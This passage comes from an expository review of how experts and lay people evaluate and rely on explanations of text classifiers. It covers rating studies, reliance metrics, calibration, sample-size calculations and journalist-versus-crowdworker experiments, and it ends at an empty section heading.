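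The experts found that SIDU-TXT highlighted the asylum claim, the travel route and characteristics such as citizenship, religion and ethnicity, but sometimes missed documentation of what the applicant had been through. Grad-CAM covered the facts and evidence more fully, including medical assessments and the order of events, but also highlighted many irrelevant passages and stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"). LIME highlighted mostly stop words. Jahromi and colleagues conclude that SIDU-TXT and Grad-CAM performed comparably and that both fell short of the experts' expectations. They report no scores and no measure of agreement between the three experts, so the result is best read as a list of strengths and faults.

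The experts judged heatmaps but did not use them to decide cases, although the paper calls the evaluation application-grounded. Their judgments also depended on what a lawyer looks for in a file. Religion and ethnicity can be grounds for asylum, so the experts credited SIDU-TXT for highlighting them. Someone auditing the model for bias might see the same highlights as a sign of discrimination.

The stop words are ambiguous too, because the network could have used them. Researchers often delete stop words before training, but Jahromi and colleagues kept them in the asylum files in case they carried legal meaning. LIME's heatmaps may have explained the network poorly, or they may have fairly shown that it relied on words it should have ignored. The experts couldn't tell which, and the researchers ran their insertion and deletion tests only on film reviews.

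### The same scores in seven formats

In a larger study, *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), clinicians gave explanations numerical ratings. The study's classifier uses transcripts of psychiatric interviews to predict whether a person is at high risk of psychosis. It divides each interview into 15 groups of symptoms, summarizes each part with a language model, and classifies the summaries. It was right for about 91% of transcripts, although 84% of the people in the data were at high risk.

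The researchers calculated SHAP scores and, with advice from clinicians, designed new ways to present them. Twenty-eight psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants then used a ten-minute questionnaire to rate how interpretable each format was.

| Format | Mean rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of the top words | 2.18 |
| Heatmap of the text | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptom groups | 3.71 |
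| One short narrative | 4.08 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 4.25 |
| Symptom chart with one narrative | 4.32 |

The standard ways of displaying SHAP scores received the two lowest ratings. All seven formats start from SHAP scores for the same classifier, so the gain of about two points comes from the presentation, not from a better analysis of what the classifier used. Clinicians reason about symptoms, and they can learn little about symptoms from a list of isolated words.

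For the favourite format, a second language model writes a narrative from the high-scoring sentence, the sentences on either side and a quotation from the interview. The classifier worked from summaries and may not have used the neighbouring sentences or the quotation. The highest-scoring sentence on its own was rated only 0.07 points lower, so a designer who wanted to stay close to the classifier could choose that format.

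Fong and colleagues also sorted 20 written comments by theme. Six favoured combining graphs with text, four called for something more concise, and only two called for a clearer description of the model's inputs and outputs.

### Ratings of written explanations

Free-text explanations read more like a colleague's opinion, and experts can rate them without learning anything about the classifier. In *TT-XAI*, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict from discharge summaries whether patients with kidney stones had stayed in hospital longer than the median. A separate language model, told to act as a clinical urologist, then wrote one to three reasoning steps for each of 20 long stays that the classifier had predicted correctly. It received only the summary in one version and the summary plus a list of keywords in the other.

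Three medical specialists rated the explanations for clarity and usefulness without knowing which version they were reading. The version with keywords averaged 3.15 out of 5, and the other averaged 2.58. This is evidence that keywords improve the writing, but not much evidence about the classifier, because the language model's prompt contained neither the classifier's prediction nor its word scores. The usefulness ratings are also hard to interpret, because doctors write a discharge summary at the end of a stay, when everyone already knows how long it lasted.

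In *Vichara* (2026), a study of Indian appeals, three practising advocates with seven to eight years' experience rated written explanations of predicted court decisions. Each advocate rated 25 explanations from each of four language models. The criteria included whether the text was readable and coherent, and whether it justifiably connected the facts to the predicted outcome. The advocates preferred the explanations from GPT-4o-mini, but those from Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on automatic measures of similarity to reference explanations.

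Experts do not always like the kind of explanation they give. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), medical experts often justified a diagnosis by ruling out the alternatives, but they gave low scores to generated explanations that did the same. A system trained to imitate the experts' justifications would have ruled out alternatives too, without learning that readers disliked this. The experts also wanted to know how reliable the explanations were and how uncertain the prediction was, which they were not told. Some suggested that less experienced doctors should get more detail.

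### Experts and wrong predictions

In the studies of hospital stays, professionals rated only explanations of correct predictions, but Löfström, Löfström and Johansson (2018), in *Interpretable Instance-Based Text Classification for Social Science Research Projects*, deliberately included explanations of wrong predictions. They worked with a Swedish media research project in which human coders had sorted newspaper articles by topic. The researchers wanted a classifier to label the articles it was confident about and pass the rest to coders with the important words highlighted.

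The classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of multiple decision trees. It learned to separate politics from social issues using 178 articles and reached 74% accuracy. The explanation method, WITE, removes one word at a time and records how the probability of each label changes.

Six experts each examined six articles. Three were senior media researchers, one of whom had written the coding instructions, and three worked with data at a media company. The experts saw the article, the highlighted words, a ranked word list and the classifier's probabilities. They answered open questions about whether the method had chosen the most important words and whether they agreed with the prediction. For two articles on which the classifier was uncertain, the experts saw no prediction. The table compares the label each expert would have given with the original coders' label.

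| Articles (12 answers in each row) | Same label as the coders | Opposite label | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct predictions | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Two confident but wrong predictions | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Two uncertain cases, no prediction shown | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The experts gave 12 answers about wrong predictions, calling the classifier correct in seven and partly correct in one. In six of those seven, they would have given the article the other label. These counts are rough because some of the experts' comments do not fit the predictions listed beside them in the paper. Still, their answers to "Is the prediction correct?" clearly conflicted with their answers to "How would you label this article?"

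Löfström and colleagues suggest that the highlighted words persuaded the experts. They describe experts who questioned a prediction, then agreed with it after finding words that supported it. This would be overreliance, the acceptance of a wrong prediction, among people who knew the material well. But nobody labelled the articles without the explanations, and the experts also disagreed with the original coders when they saw no prediction, so some of the five opposite labels may simply reflect difficult articles. The researchers call their findings indicative because there were only six experts.

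### Four questions that sound alike

The *Harbour Gazette* example shows why researchers can't pool answers to different rating questions. Suppose again that the classifier flags the report about confiscated passports because of the newspaper's name. An inspector sees two explanations, one highlighting "collected their passports" and the other highlighting "Harbour Gazette".

| Question | "collected their passports" | "Harbour Gazette" |
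|---|---|---|
| Is this correct evidence for the label? | Yes | No |
| Does it convince you that the label is right? | Yes | No |
| Would it help you with this report? | Yes, unless she has already seen the passage | Only as a reason to distrust the flag |
| Does it help you understand the classifier? | She may think so, but it misleads her | Yes |

Averaging the four questions would favour the passports and hide the one question on which the newspaper's name is the better explanation. Averaging across studies would also hide differences, because the asylum experts assessed legal relevance, the psychosis clinicians interpretability, and the kidney specialists clarity and usefulness. The psychosis clinicians' 4.32 and the kidney specialists' 3.15 therefore do not show that one system's explanations are better.

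The last question is the hardest for raters to answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgements of faithfulness applies to professionals too, because a professional who sees only the report, the label and the highlights will rate plausibility even if the word on the form is "faithfulness".

Researchers can also show raters the analyses behind the explanations. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), which concerns predictions from patients' measurements over time rather than from text, four hospital specialists compared pairs of written explanations for 50 episodes. They first scored the reasoning and how far a doctor could act on it, without knowing which method each explanation was based on. After locking those scores, they saw the underlying analyses and scored faithfulness. With this procedure, a clinician can catch a sentence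 that the analysis doesn't support, but still can't tell whether the analysis is right about the model.

The specialists' majority votes favored the same method as a language model's scores for the same explanations. The specialists agreed only weakly with one another on individual pairs, partly because some declared ties more readily than others. A few raters may therefore be enough to suggest which of two methods professionals prefer overall, but not to establish that a particular explanation is good.

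### From ratings to usefulness

Ratings take little effort to collect and can identify explanations that no professional would use. For example, *Automatic explanation of the classification of Spanish legal judgments* (González-González, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that sorts court judgments by area of law. It uses a random forest whose trees check how often particular words or strings of letters occur, and it explains a label with a sentence that lists the relevant terms. A lawyer at the company that supplied the judgments reviewed up to 50 frequent terms for each area of law, answering whether each term was relevant in legal texts and whether it was relevant to that area.

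She accepted at least 90% of the terms for most areas of law, and the lowest rate was 74%, for prison law. The terms she rejected included "eral se" and "l segur", which mean nothing to a reader. A formal test of faithfulness would not have removed them, because the classifier did use them. The researchers think "l segur" probably comes from "seguridad social", Spanish for social security, so it may well have been a sensible clue for the classifier. Their system lists the terms she approved first, for lawyers, and puts the rest under "other terms taken into account", where a model auditor can still see them.

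The lawyer could judge every term on the list correctly and still have no way to notice what it left out. The explanation includes a term only if a tree required it to occur more than a certain number of times, so it does not show when a tree relied on a word being rare or absent. She also rated terms for whole areas of law, not explanations of single judgments. She was the only rater, so it is unknown whether another lawyer would have agreed.

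Low ratings are therefore more informative than high ones. If most clinicians cannot interpret a bar chart of words, the chart is unlikely to help them as it is, although its underlying scores may be worth presenting differently. A low rating can also give a model auditor a clue about the classifier. The media experts complained about insignificant words, and WITE had shown that "light" and "Japan" counted towards politics across the whole collection of articles. The classifier had probably learned coincidental associations because it had so few articles to learn from.

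A high rating is less conclusive, since an explanation can be just as persuasive when the prediction is wrong. *T-FIX* (2025) describes the results of human studies as mixed, because explanations sometimes help understanding but sometimes add little or lead people to trust a model too much. If raters see only correct predictions, their ratings cannot show whether the explanations cause too much trust.

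Preferences and performance sometimes improve together. *Explainable NLLP* (Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 40 papers on explainable language processing in law, describes a study in which people checked summaries of legal documents. Highlights raised their preference ratings and reduced the time they took, but the researchers knew about the time saved because they had measured it. Resck and colleagues find that the papers they surveyed generally do not discuss the role and value of explanations. Experiments with journalists and content moderators have collected decisions as well as ratings of trust, usefulness or preference, so researchers can check whether the explanations people like are the ones that help them.

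## Designing and measuring experiments with professionals

To show that explanations help professionals, an experiment must also measure how well those professionals work without explanations. In *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022) define an explanation's usefulness as what it adds to the raw prediction when someone has to make a decision. To measure this, researchers need a task where help is possible, a fair comparison and enough participants to tell a real difference from chance.

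### Choosing a task

Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, set five criteria for a suitable task:

1. It has a real application, so someone wants the model's output and acts on it. CommonsenseQA, a popular set of questions such as what a waiter does at the end of a meal, has none.
2. Its inputs are realistic. In PubHealth, a model checks a claim using a fact-checker's report on that same claim, but no such report exists for a new claim.
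3. It takes notable effort, or people do it badly. Laptop reviews averaging 15 words fail this test because anyone can see whether the reviewer was pleased.
4. Mistakes can cause harm.
5. The model is good enough to be worth consulting, but not good enough to work alone.

The researchers applied these criteria to 53 English datasets from research on explanations. Thirty had a real application and realistic inputs, and 17 of those also took effort or were difficult. Only six of the 17 carried more than a low risk. Two of the six had badly damaged text, which left four. In one of the damaged datasets, only 38 of 100 sampled items were usable.

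Some of these judgments were rough. The researchers estimated effort mainly from length, using a threshold of 272 words, which takes about a minute to read. The *Harbour Gazette* report is far shorter, so an inspector could read it about as fast as an explanation of it. The researchers acknowledge that length is an imperfect measure, because a keyword search can make a long document easy and some short documents are still hard. They also judged the severity of possible harms themselves.

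The fifth criterion depends on the current model, so researchers must recheck it. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues trained Flan-T5-3B, a medium-sized language model, on each of the four remaining tasks. The scores below are F1 averaged over the labels, except for the human score on Indian appeals, which is accuracy.

| Task | Earlier model | Flan-T5-3B (2024) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContractNLI: does a non-disclosure agreement support or contradict a statement, or not mention it? | 59.6 | 84.1 | – |
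| SciFact-Open: do research abstracts support a scientific claim? | 52.4 | 75.2 | 89.1 |
| ILDC: did India's Supreme Court accept an appeal? | 76.5 | 78.0 | 93.9 |
| EvidenceInference v2: does a treatment raise or lower an outcome? | – | 48.5 | – |

The contract scores exclude the "not mentioned" label. The gains on contracts and scientific claims made it reasonable to pair people with a model on those tasks. The treatment task remained unsuitable because the search step found the right article for only 3% of questions, although the model scored about 89 when given the right article. These scores are from 2024, so anyone planning a new experiment on scientific claims, appeals or treatments should first test a current model.

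*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on the 2,091 contract test questions without training them on the task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 83.2% correctly, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 82.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 81.8%. In 2024, Flan-T5-3B, which was trained on the task, answered 88.7% correctly. In *Breaking Bureaucracy* (Baratov, van Stein and Verberne, 2026), the best open model that an organization can run on its own computers reached 81.2%. Such models matter to government inspectorates, which often can't send confidential documents to an outside company.

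Contract checking therefore still seems to meet the fifth criterion, although a model can have serious weaknesses that a single accuracy figure doesn't show. Claude Sonnet 5 recognized only 55% of the contradictions, and contradictions may be what a lawyer is looking for. All these figures measure agreement with the existing labels, some of which are probably wrong.

### Measuring accuracy and reliance

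Whether the final decision is right is the obvious outcome to measure, but a professional can reach a right or wrong decision in several ways. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore ask each participant to decide both before and after seeing the model's advice. For example, an inspector could read 20 reports and answer yes or no, before and after the advice on each, to whether an employer is withholding identity documents.

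| Her first answer | Prediction | Reports | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Researchers could calculate all of the following from these 20 reports:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the inspector alone | (10 + 3) / 20 | 65% |
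| Accuracy of the model alone | (10 + 5) / 20 | 75% |
| Accuracy of the two as a team | (10 + 3 + 2) / 20 | 75% |
| Overreliance: wrong predictions that match her final answer | (1 + 2) / 5 | 60% |
| Underreliance: right predictions that she rejects | 2 / 15 | 13% |
| Relative AI reliance: own errors corrected after right advice | 3 / 5 | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance: own right answers kept against wrong advice | 2 / 3 | 67% |

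The simple overreliance rate of 60% overstates how often the model misled the inspector, because she had already made two of her three errors before she saw the prediction. Schemmer and colleagues' rates leave out every case in which the person and the model agreed from the start, since those cases can't show whether the person relied on the model. By this stricter count, wrong advice misled her in one case out of three.

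The two rates also determine whether the team does better than the model. Let $C$ be the number of cases in which the person is first wrong and the advice is right, and $I$ the number in which the person is first right and the advice is wrong. If nobody changes an answer that the model agrees with, the team beats the model only when

$$\text{RSR} \times I > (1 - \text{RAIR}) \times C$$

where RAIR is relative AI reliance and RSR relative self-reliance. The left side counts the model's errors that the person avoids, and the right side counts the good advice that the person refuses. For the inspector both sides equal 2, so the team only matches the model. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for teams that beat both the person and the model.

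If explanations persuade her to accept every prediction, relative AI reliance rises to 100%, relative self-reliance falls to zero, and the team's accuracy stays at 75%. A researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had changed nothing, even though the inspector had stopped checking the model's predictions.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that the literature has no settled definition of appropriate reliance. By a common definition it gives, people rely appropriately when they agree with right recommendations and disagree with wrong ones. For a yes-or-no question, the share of decisions that meet this definition equals the team's accuracy, so measuring that share would not reveal the inspector's change in behaviour either.

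Experiments have produced similar patterns. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, 199 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were fake. With LIME highlights, they corrected 39% of their own errors after correct advice, compared with 30% without highlights, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. They kept their correct answers against wrong advice about as often with highlights (69%) as without (72%). In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to accept correct advice more often than word-importance explanations did, but people who saw examples also rejected wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation.

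Combined scores can hide this kind of trade-off. In two comparisons in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice in 38% of cases with explanations and 40% without, and the effect of explanations on whether participants followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Researchers should therefore report results for right and wrong advice separately.

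Asking participants how much they relied on the system is a poor substitute for measuring what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, self-reported reliance correlated at 0.43 with how often people followed the advice, so it accounted for only about 18% of the variation.

### Choosing a comparison

Suppose inspectors reach 65% accuracy with the document alone and 75% when they also see a prediction and highlights. The highlights may have contributed nothing, because inspectors might have reached 75% without them. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues recommend comparing explanations with a stronger baseline that shows people the prediction and the model's confidence in it. A confidence score takes a second to read, so an explanation should have to improve on it. Of the eight earlier studies in their review, only two made this comparison with a calibrated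 score, and only one of those found that explanations helped.

A score is calibrated if predictions with a confidence of 0.90 are right about 90% of the time. Temperature scaling, a common way to achieve this, divides the model's raw score $z_i$ for each label by a constant $T$ before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Researchers choose $T$ using separate documents with known labels. A value above 1 lowers an overconfident model's confidence without changing its predictions. Scaling can't fix scores that are unrelated to accuracy. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues found no correlation between their contract model's confidence and whether it was right. Of the ten open models that Baratov and colleagues tested on contracts, only two of the smaller ones assigned probabilities that reliably reflected correctness for all three labels. If the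 confidence score is uninformative, the experiment compares explanations with a weaker baseline than its design suggests, so researchers should check the score beforehand.

Another useful comparison would be highlights that don't come from the model. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues suggest marking words that a contract shares with the statement under review. If these help lawyers as much as the model's highlights, the benefit comes from finding the relevant clause, and an ordinary search tool could provide the same benefit.

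### First guesses and time limits

To separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, an experiment could ask for three decisions: one on the document alone, one after the prediction and one after the explanation. But making three decisions on the same contract is tiring, and people become less likely to change their minds. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues recommend asking for only two. Participants make a first decision with the option of seeing the prediction and its confidence, then see the explanation and decide again. Any change between the two decisions comes after the explanation, although some of it may be due to a second look at the document.

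The first guess also changes the task. At work, an inspector may see the prediction and highlights as soon as she opens a report. If she has to answer before seeing them, she thinks about the case more and may be reluctant to change her answer. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that this could explain why their participants so rarely accepted correct advice. A second experiment could avoid the problem by showing one group the document with the explanation from the start and another group the document without it, but it couldn't show which individual answers the explanation changed.

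Another difficulty is that experts often do the task very well without help. People averaged about 94% on the Indian appeals, which leaves little room for improvement. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues gave five people with legal backgrounds one long contract question each, and four answered correctly. They conclude that experiments with experts should limit the time for each case, since the practical question is whether assistance lets experts work faster without losing accuracy.

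The time limit can affect the result. Reading an explanation takes time, so a very short limit puts the group that receives explanations at a disadvantage, while a generous limit lets everyone read the whole document. A limit close to the time professionals normally have would be easiest to defend. If there is no usual time, researchers could let people work at their own pace and record both time and accuracy.

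Participants should also be able to answer "I don't know", as Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues recommend. An inspector who is unsure at work can ask a colleague. If an experiment forces her to choose, she may seem more reliant on the model than she would be in her job.

### How many professionals are enough

Professionals are expensive and hard to recruit, so many studies have only a handful. For two groups of $n$ people each, the usual formula for the smallest difference that an experiment can reliably detect is

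$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the conventional 5% significance level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

| People in each group | Smallest reliably detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 9 | 1.32 standard deviations |
| 20 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.56 |
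| 100 | 0.40 |

If accuracy varies between inspectors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an experiment with nine inspectors per group can reliably detect only improvements of about 13 points or more. If explanations improved accuracy by 5 points, a worthwhile gain, the experiment would have less than a one-in-five chance of finding a significant effect. An observed improvement would have to be at least 9 points to be significant, so any significant improvement would exaggerate the benefit. A null result would provide very little evidence about whether explanations help.

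The reliance rates are even less stable, because they use only cases where the person and the model disagree. The inspector's relative self-reliance came from three reports, and one different decision would have changed it from 67% to 33% or 100%. Researchers can stabilize the rates by including more wrong predictions. Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews so that half of the predictions were wrong, although their classifier was 86% accurate. But participants who see so many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

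### Using several decisions from each person

One way to get more from a small group is to have everyone work both with and without explanations, on different documents. Each person then serves as her own comparison, and differences in skill between people largely cancel out. If $\rho$ is the correlation between people's scores under the two conditions, and all $n$ people take part in both, the formula becomes

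$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

If 18 people each work in both conditions and their scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, the smallest reliably detectable difference is 0.66 standard deviations, half of what it would be if they were split into two groups of nine. Researchers need to vary the order of the conditions and which documents are used in each. Otherwise, practice or an easier set of documents could look like an effect of the explanations. Someone who has seen highlights may also keep looking for the same words after the highlights are removed.

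Having each person decide many cases also helps, but less than adding the same number of independent decisions would, because a careful inspector tends to be right on many of her cases. Nine inspectors who each judge 20 reports make 180 decisions. If decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, those 180 carry about as much information as 62 independent ones. Decisions about the same document can also be correlated, since a confusing contract can mislead everyone who reads it. When Zhang and colleagues tested models, they therefore treated repeated answers about a contract as extra observations but not as extra contracts.

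Mixed-effects models handle both kinds of dependence. For a right-or-wrong decision by person $i$ on document $j$, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{1-P(\text{right})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{ij} + u_i + v_j$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the person saw an explanation and 0 otherwise, $u_i$ is the person's skill, and $v_j$ is how easy the document is. The model treats $u_i$ and $v_j$ as random draws from wider populations of people and documents. The effect of the explanation is $\beta_1$. If it is 0.4, someone with a 70% chance of being right without an explanation has about a 78% chance with one. Researchers can add a term that lets the effect differ between right and wrong predictions, and another that lets it vary from person to person.

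This only partly makes up for a small sample. The model can separate the effect of an inspector's skill from the effect of a report's difficulty, but nine inspectors are too few to estimate reliably how much inspectors in general differ. If all nine work in the same office and follow the same guidelines, even a thousand decisions from each wouldn't show how inspectors elsewhere would respond.

### When the reference label is wrong

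All of these measures assume that researchers know the right answer. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues had reason to doubt this after participants in their contract-checking experiment objected to the answers they were given. One of the researchers reviewed 29 cases that the model had supposedly got wrong, and changed 11 of the reference labels. On these cases, the participants' F1 score rose from 35% to 79%. The review could hardly have lowered the score, because the researcher changed a label only after agreeing with the participant's reasoning, but 11 doubtful labels out of 29 is still a large share.

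Wrong reference labels tend to be concentrated among a good model's apparent errors. If a model is wrong on 7 of 100 documents, and 3 of the other 93 have wrong reference labels, it appears to make 10 errors, 3 of which are label errors. Researchers use these apparent errors to measure overreliance, so a professional who sensibly accepts a correct prediction can be counted as misled by the model.

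The inspector and the model were both "wrong" on two of the 20 reports, and the reference labels for those two are worth rechecking. If both labels are wrong, her accuracy without the model rises from 65% to 75%, and the accuracy of both the model and the team rises from 75% to 85%. The simple overreliance rate falls from 60% to 33%. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance don't change, because they exclude cases where she and the model initially agreed, but wrong labels in the other cases could distort them just as easily.

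Researchers should ask independent experts to check the labels before the experiment starts. If the experts check only the cases in which the model and the label disagree, their corrections can only raise the model's measured accuracy or leave it unchanged, so they should also check a sample of the cases in which the two agree.

### Substitutes for experts

Online workers and students are much cheaper than professionals, but they may use explanations differently. To reject a wrong prediction, a person has to notice that the highlighted evidence doesn't support it, which often takes knowledge of the subject. A labour inspector would recognize that the travel agent in the *Gazette* had an innocent reason to collect passports, while a lay reader might see the word highlighted and agree with the label. But a lay reader may also have more to learn from a correct explanation. Results from lay people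 could therefore overstate or understate the benefit for experts.

Schemmer and colleagues' participants classified only about 55% of hotel reviews correctly before they received advice, barely better than guessing, so their response to highlights is weak evidence of how people who already do the task well would respond. The researchers acknowledge that using online workers may limit how far their results generalize, but note that much detection of fake content happens in online communities. Law students are closer to the target population for contract checking, but they may not yet know which clauses practising lawyers check first or how much time a routine contract deserves.

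Recruiting professionals online doesn't guarantee that participants are experts. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues looked for people with a degree in administration and law who worked in legal functions, and paid them $12.45 an hour, much less than practising lawyers usually earn. Some participants behaved suspiciously in early trials, so the researchers added an entrance exam of six multiple-choice questions about contracts, written so that anyone who read the text could answer them. About 74% passed. Such an exam screens out people who don't read the text, but it doesn't distinguish lawyers from attentive lay people. A better screening test would include a few cases that practising experts usually get right and lay people usually get wrong.

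## Experiments comparing experts with lay people

Researchers can test whether results from lay people apply to professionals by giving both groups the same documents, predictions and explanations. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* with 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists, who judged how truthful news items were.

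### Journalists and crowdworkers judging news

Each participant judged eight items from the fact-checking websites Snopes and PolitiFact, about the environment, crime or gender. They rated each item before and after seeing the rating of an AI system. The system was simulated, and the researchers made its rating wrong for two of the eight items, so its accuracy was 75%. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions:

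- **No explanation:** the item, its source and date, and the system's rating.
- **Highlights:** the same, plus a readability grade, with yellow marking passages that bore on the item's truthfulness and blue marking emotional language.
- **Free text:** the same as the first version, plus a short written justification of the rating.

People wrote or marked all the explanations. Schmitt and colleagues describe the free-text ones as an idealized version of what a future system might produce. These could draw on sources the article didn't mention, so they could give readers new evidence about the news as well as a reason for the rating. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to good explanations, and real classifiers may produce worse ones.

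| Accuracy | Alone | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 0.75 | – |
| Crowdworkers | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Journalists | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The crowdworkers improved significantly and ended up more accurate than the system. The journalists' gain of one percentage point was not significant. The journalists were significantly more accurate than the crowdworkers with highlights, but not with free text. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that free-text explanations brought crowdworkers close to the level of experts.

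But only 8 journalists saw the version without explanations, 9 saw the one with highlights and 10 saw the one with free text. (A table in the paper's appendix gives 10, 7 and 10.) By the formula in the previous section, groups of 8 and 10 can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or harm to the journalists from explanations. For the same reason, the lack of a significant difference between the journalists and the crowdworkers who saw free text is weak evidence that the two groups performed equally well.

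The explanations did improve the journalists' opinion of the system. They rated both versions with explanations as more useful than the version without. In the final questionnaire, journalists who had seen explanations also reported significantly more trust in the system, although the increase in their ratings after each item was not significant. Judged by these ratings alone, the explanations would have seemed a success with journalists.

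However, both scores are hard to interpret. Participants in the version without explanations still had to rate how useful the explanations were, which probably lowered that version's score. The trust questionnaire included statements such as "It is easy to follow what the AI-System does", so an explanation could raise the trust score without making anyone more willing to accept a rating.

To measure how far people followed the system, the researchers calculated how much of the distance towards its rating each person moved. If $R_0$ is the person's first rating, $R_1$ the second and $R_{AI}$ the system's,

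$$\text{AI preference} = \min\left(1,\; \max\left(0,\; \frac{R_1 - R_0}{R_{AI} - R_0}\right)\right)$$

Suppose a journalist first rates an article as 80% truthful, the system's rating is 20%, and she then lowers hers to 65%. She has moved 15 of the 60 points between her first rating and the system's, so her score is 0.25. If her first rating matches the system's, she scores 1 for keeping it and 0 for changing it.

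Both groups followed the system less when it was wrong, and the journalists followed wrong ratings much less than the crowdworkers did. Still, both groups became less accurate on the two wrongly rated items after they saw the system's rating. The researchers had deliberately put the wrong ratings on one clearly true and one clearly false item, to make the errors easier to notice. A journalist might do worse with a wrong rating on an article that mixes facts and falsehoods. This choice may also have helped the crowdworkers to beat the system, because its errors were on the items where people could most easily correct them.

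Schmitt and colleagues suggest that media literacy protects people from trusting the system blindly. Among the journalists, those with higher literacy scores did better on the wrongly labelled items. But participants rated their own skills, and dividing 27 journalists into three literacy levels leaves few in each. They also report that the journalists had significantly higher media literacy than the crowdworkers, but the paper's appendix lists averages of 5.67 out of 7 for the journalists and 5.73 for the crowdworkers.

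The system helped the crowdworkers but not the journalists, possibly because the journalists had less room to improve, could check the ratings against their own knowledge, or distrusted the system.

### Less room to improve

The journalists got about seven of the eight items right on their own, so even perfect help could have added only about one more. The system was 75% accurate, so accepting every rating would have lowered the journalists' accuracy from 88% to 75% and raised the crowdworkers' slightly, from 73% to 75%. The news experiment therefore can't show whether explanations would help journalists if the items were harder or the system more accurate.

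Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 online workers, two groups that had equal room to improve. Participants judged whether written replies to a student were effective praise, which among other things means praising effort rather than ability. GPT-4 labelled each reply, highlighted the parts it identified as good praise and wrote a justification. Everyone judged 20 replies in each of five conditions, and GPT-4 mislabelled four replies in each set of 20.

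| Shown with the reply | Accuracy | Errors where GPT-4 was wrong | Errors where GPT-4 was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% / 71% | 52% / 54% | 25% / 22% |
| Label | 70% / 74% | 66% / 76% | 21% / 13% |
| Label and highlights | 71% / 76% | 65% / 79% | 20% / 10% |
| Label and reasoning | 73% / 75% | 75% / 80% | 16% / 12% |
| Label, highlights and reasoning | 73% / 77% | 72% / 84% | 16% / 8% |

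*Each cell gives the tutors' result, then the online workers'.*

The tutors followed GPT-4's labels less than the online workers did. When a label was wrong, seeing it raised the tutors' error rate by 14 percentage points and the workers' by 22. When a label was right, seeing it lowered the tutors' error rate by about 4 points and the workers' by about 9. Less room to improve can't explain the tutors' smaller improvement, because the two groups were about equally accurate without help.

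It is doubtful, though, that the tutors count as experts at this task if they were no better than the online workers at judging praise. Their average age was 22, compared with 39 for the online workers. Both groups had also just completed a training module on effective praise, which may have removed any advantage the tutors started with. The tutors gained less accuracy from GPT-4's help overall, but the difference in gain between the groups was not significant.

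The explanations did little to improve either group's accuracy. Written reasoning made people follow GPT-4 more often, whether it was right or wrong, and highlights had no significant effect on either kind of error. Judging a reply took about 6 or 7 seconds with the label alone but 10 to 13 seconds with an explanation. Accepting every label would have given 80% accuracy, more than either group achieved in any condition.

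Experts can improve a great deal with AI help when a task is hard enough for them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a quiz tournament for 23 experienced players, who competed in teams on questions written to be hard for both people and AI. Each team first gave its own answer, then saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the AI answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time, so the teams did more than blindly copy the AI.

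The explanations seem to have played a small part in this. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted why teams changed their answers. Teams followed agreement between the AI systems in 54.8% of cases, used their own knowledge in 35.0%, and relied on an explanation in only 4.4%. Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question were associated with teams abandoning wrong answers 12% more often, but the researchers didn't vary the explanations experimentally, so easier questions could account for this. The tournament also had no lay players, so it can't show whether experts gained more or less than lay people would have.

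### Knowledge to check against

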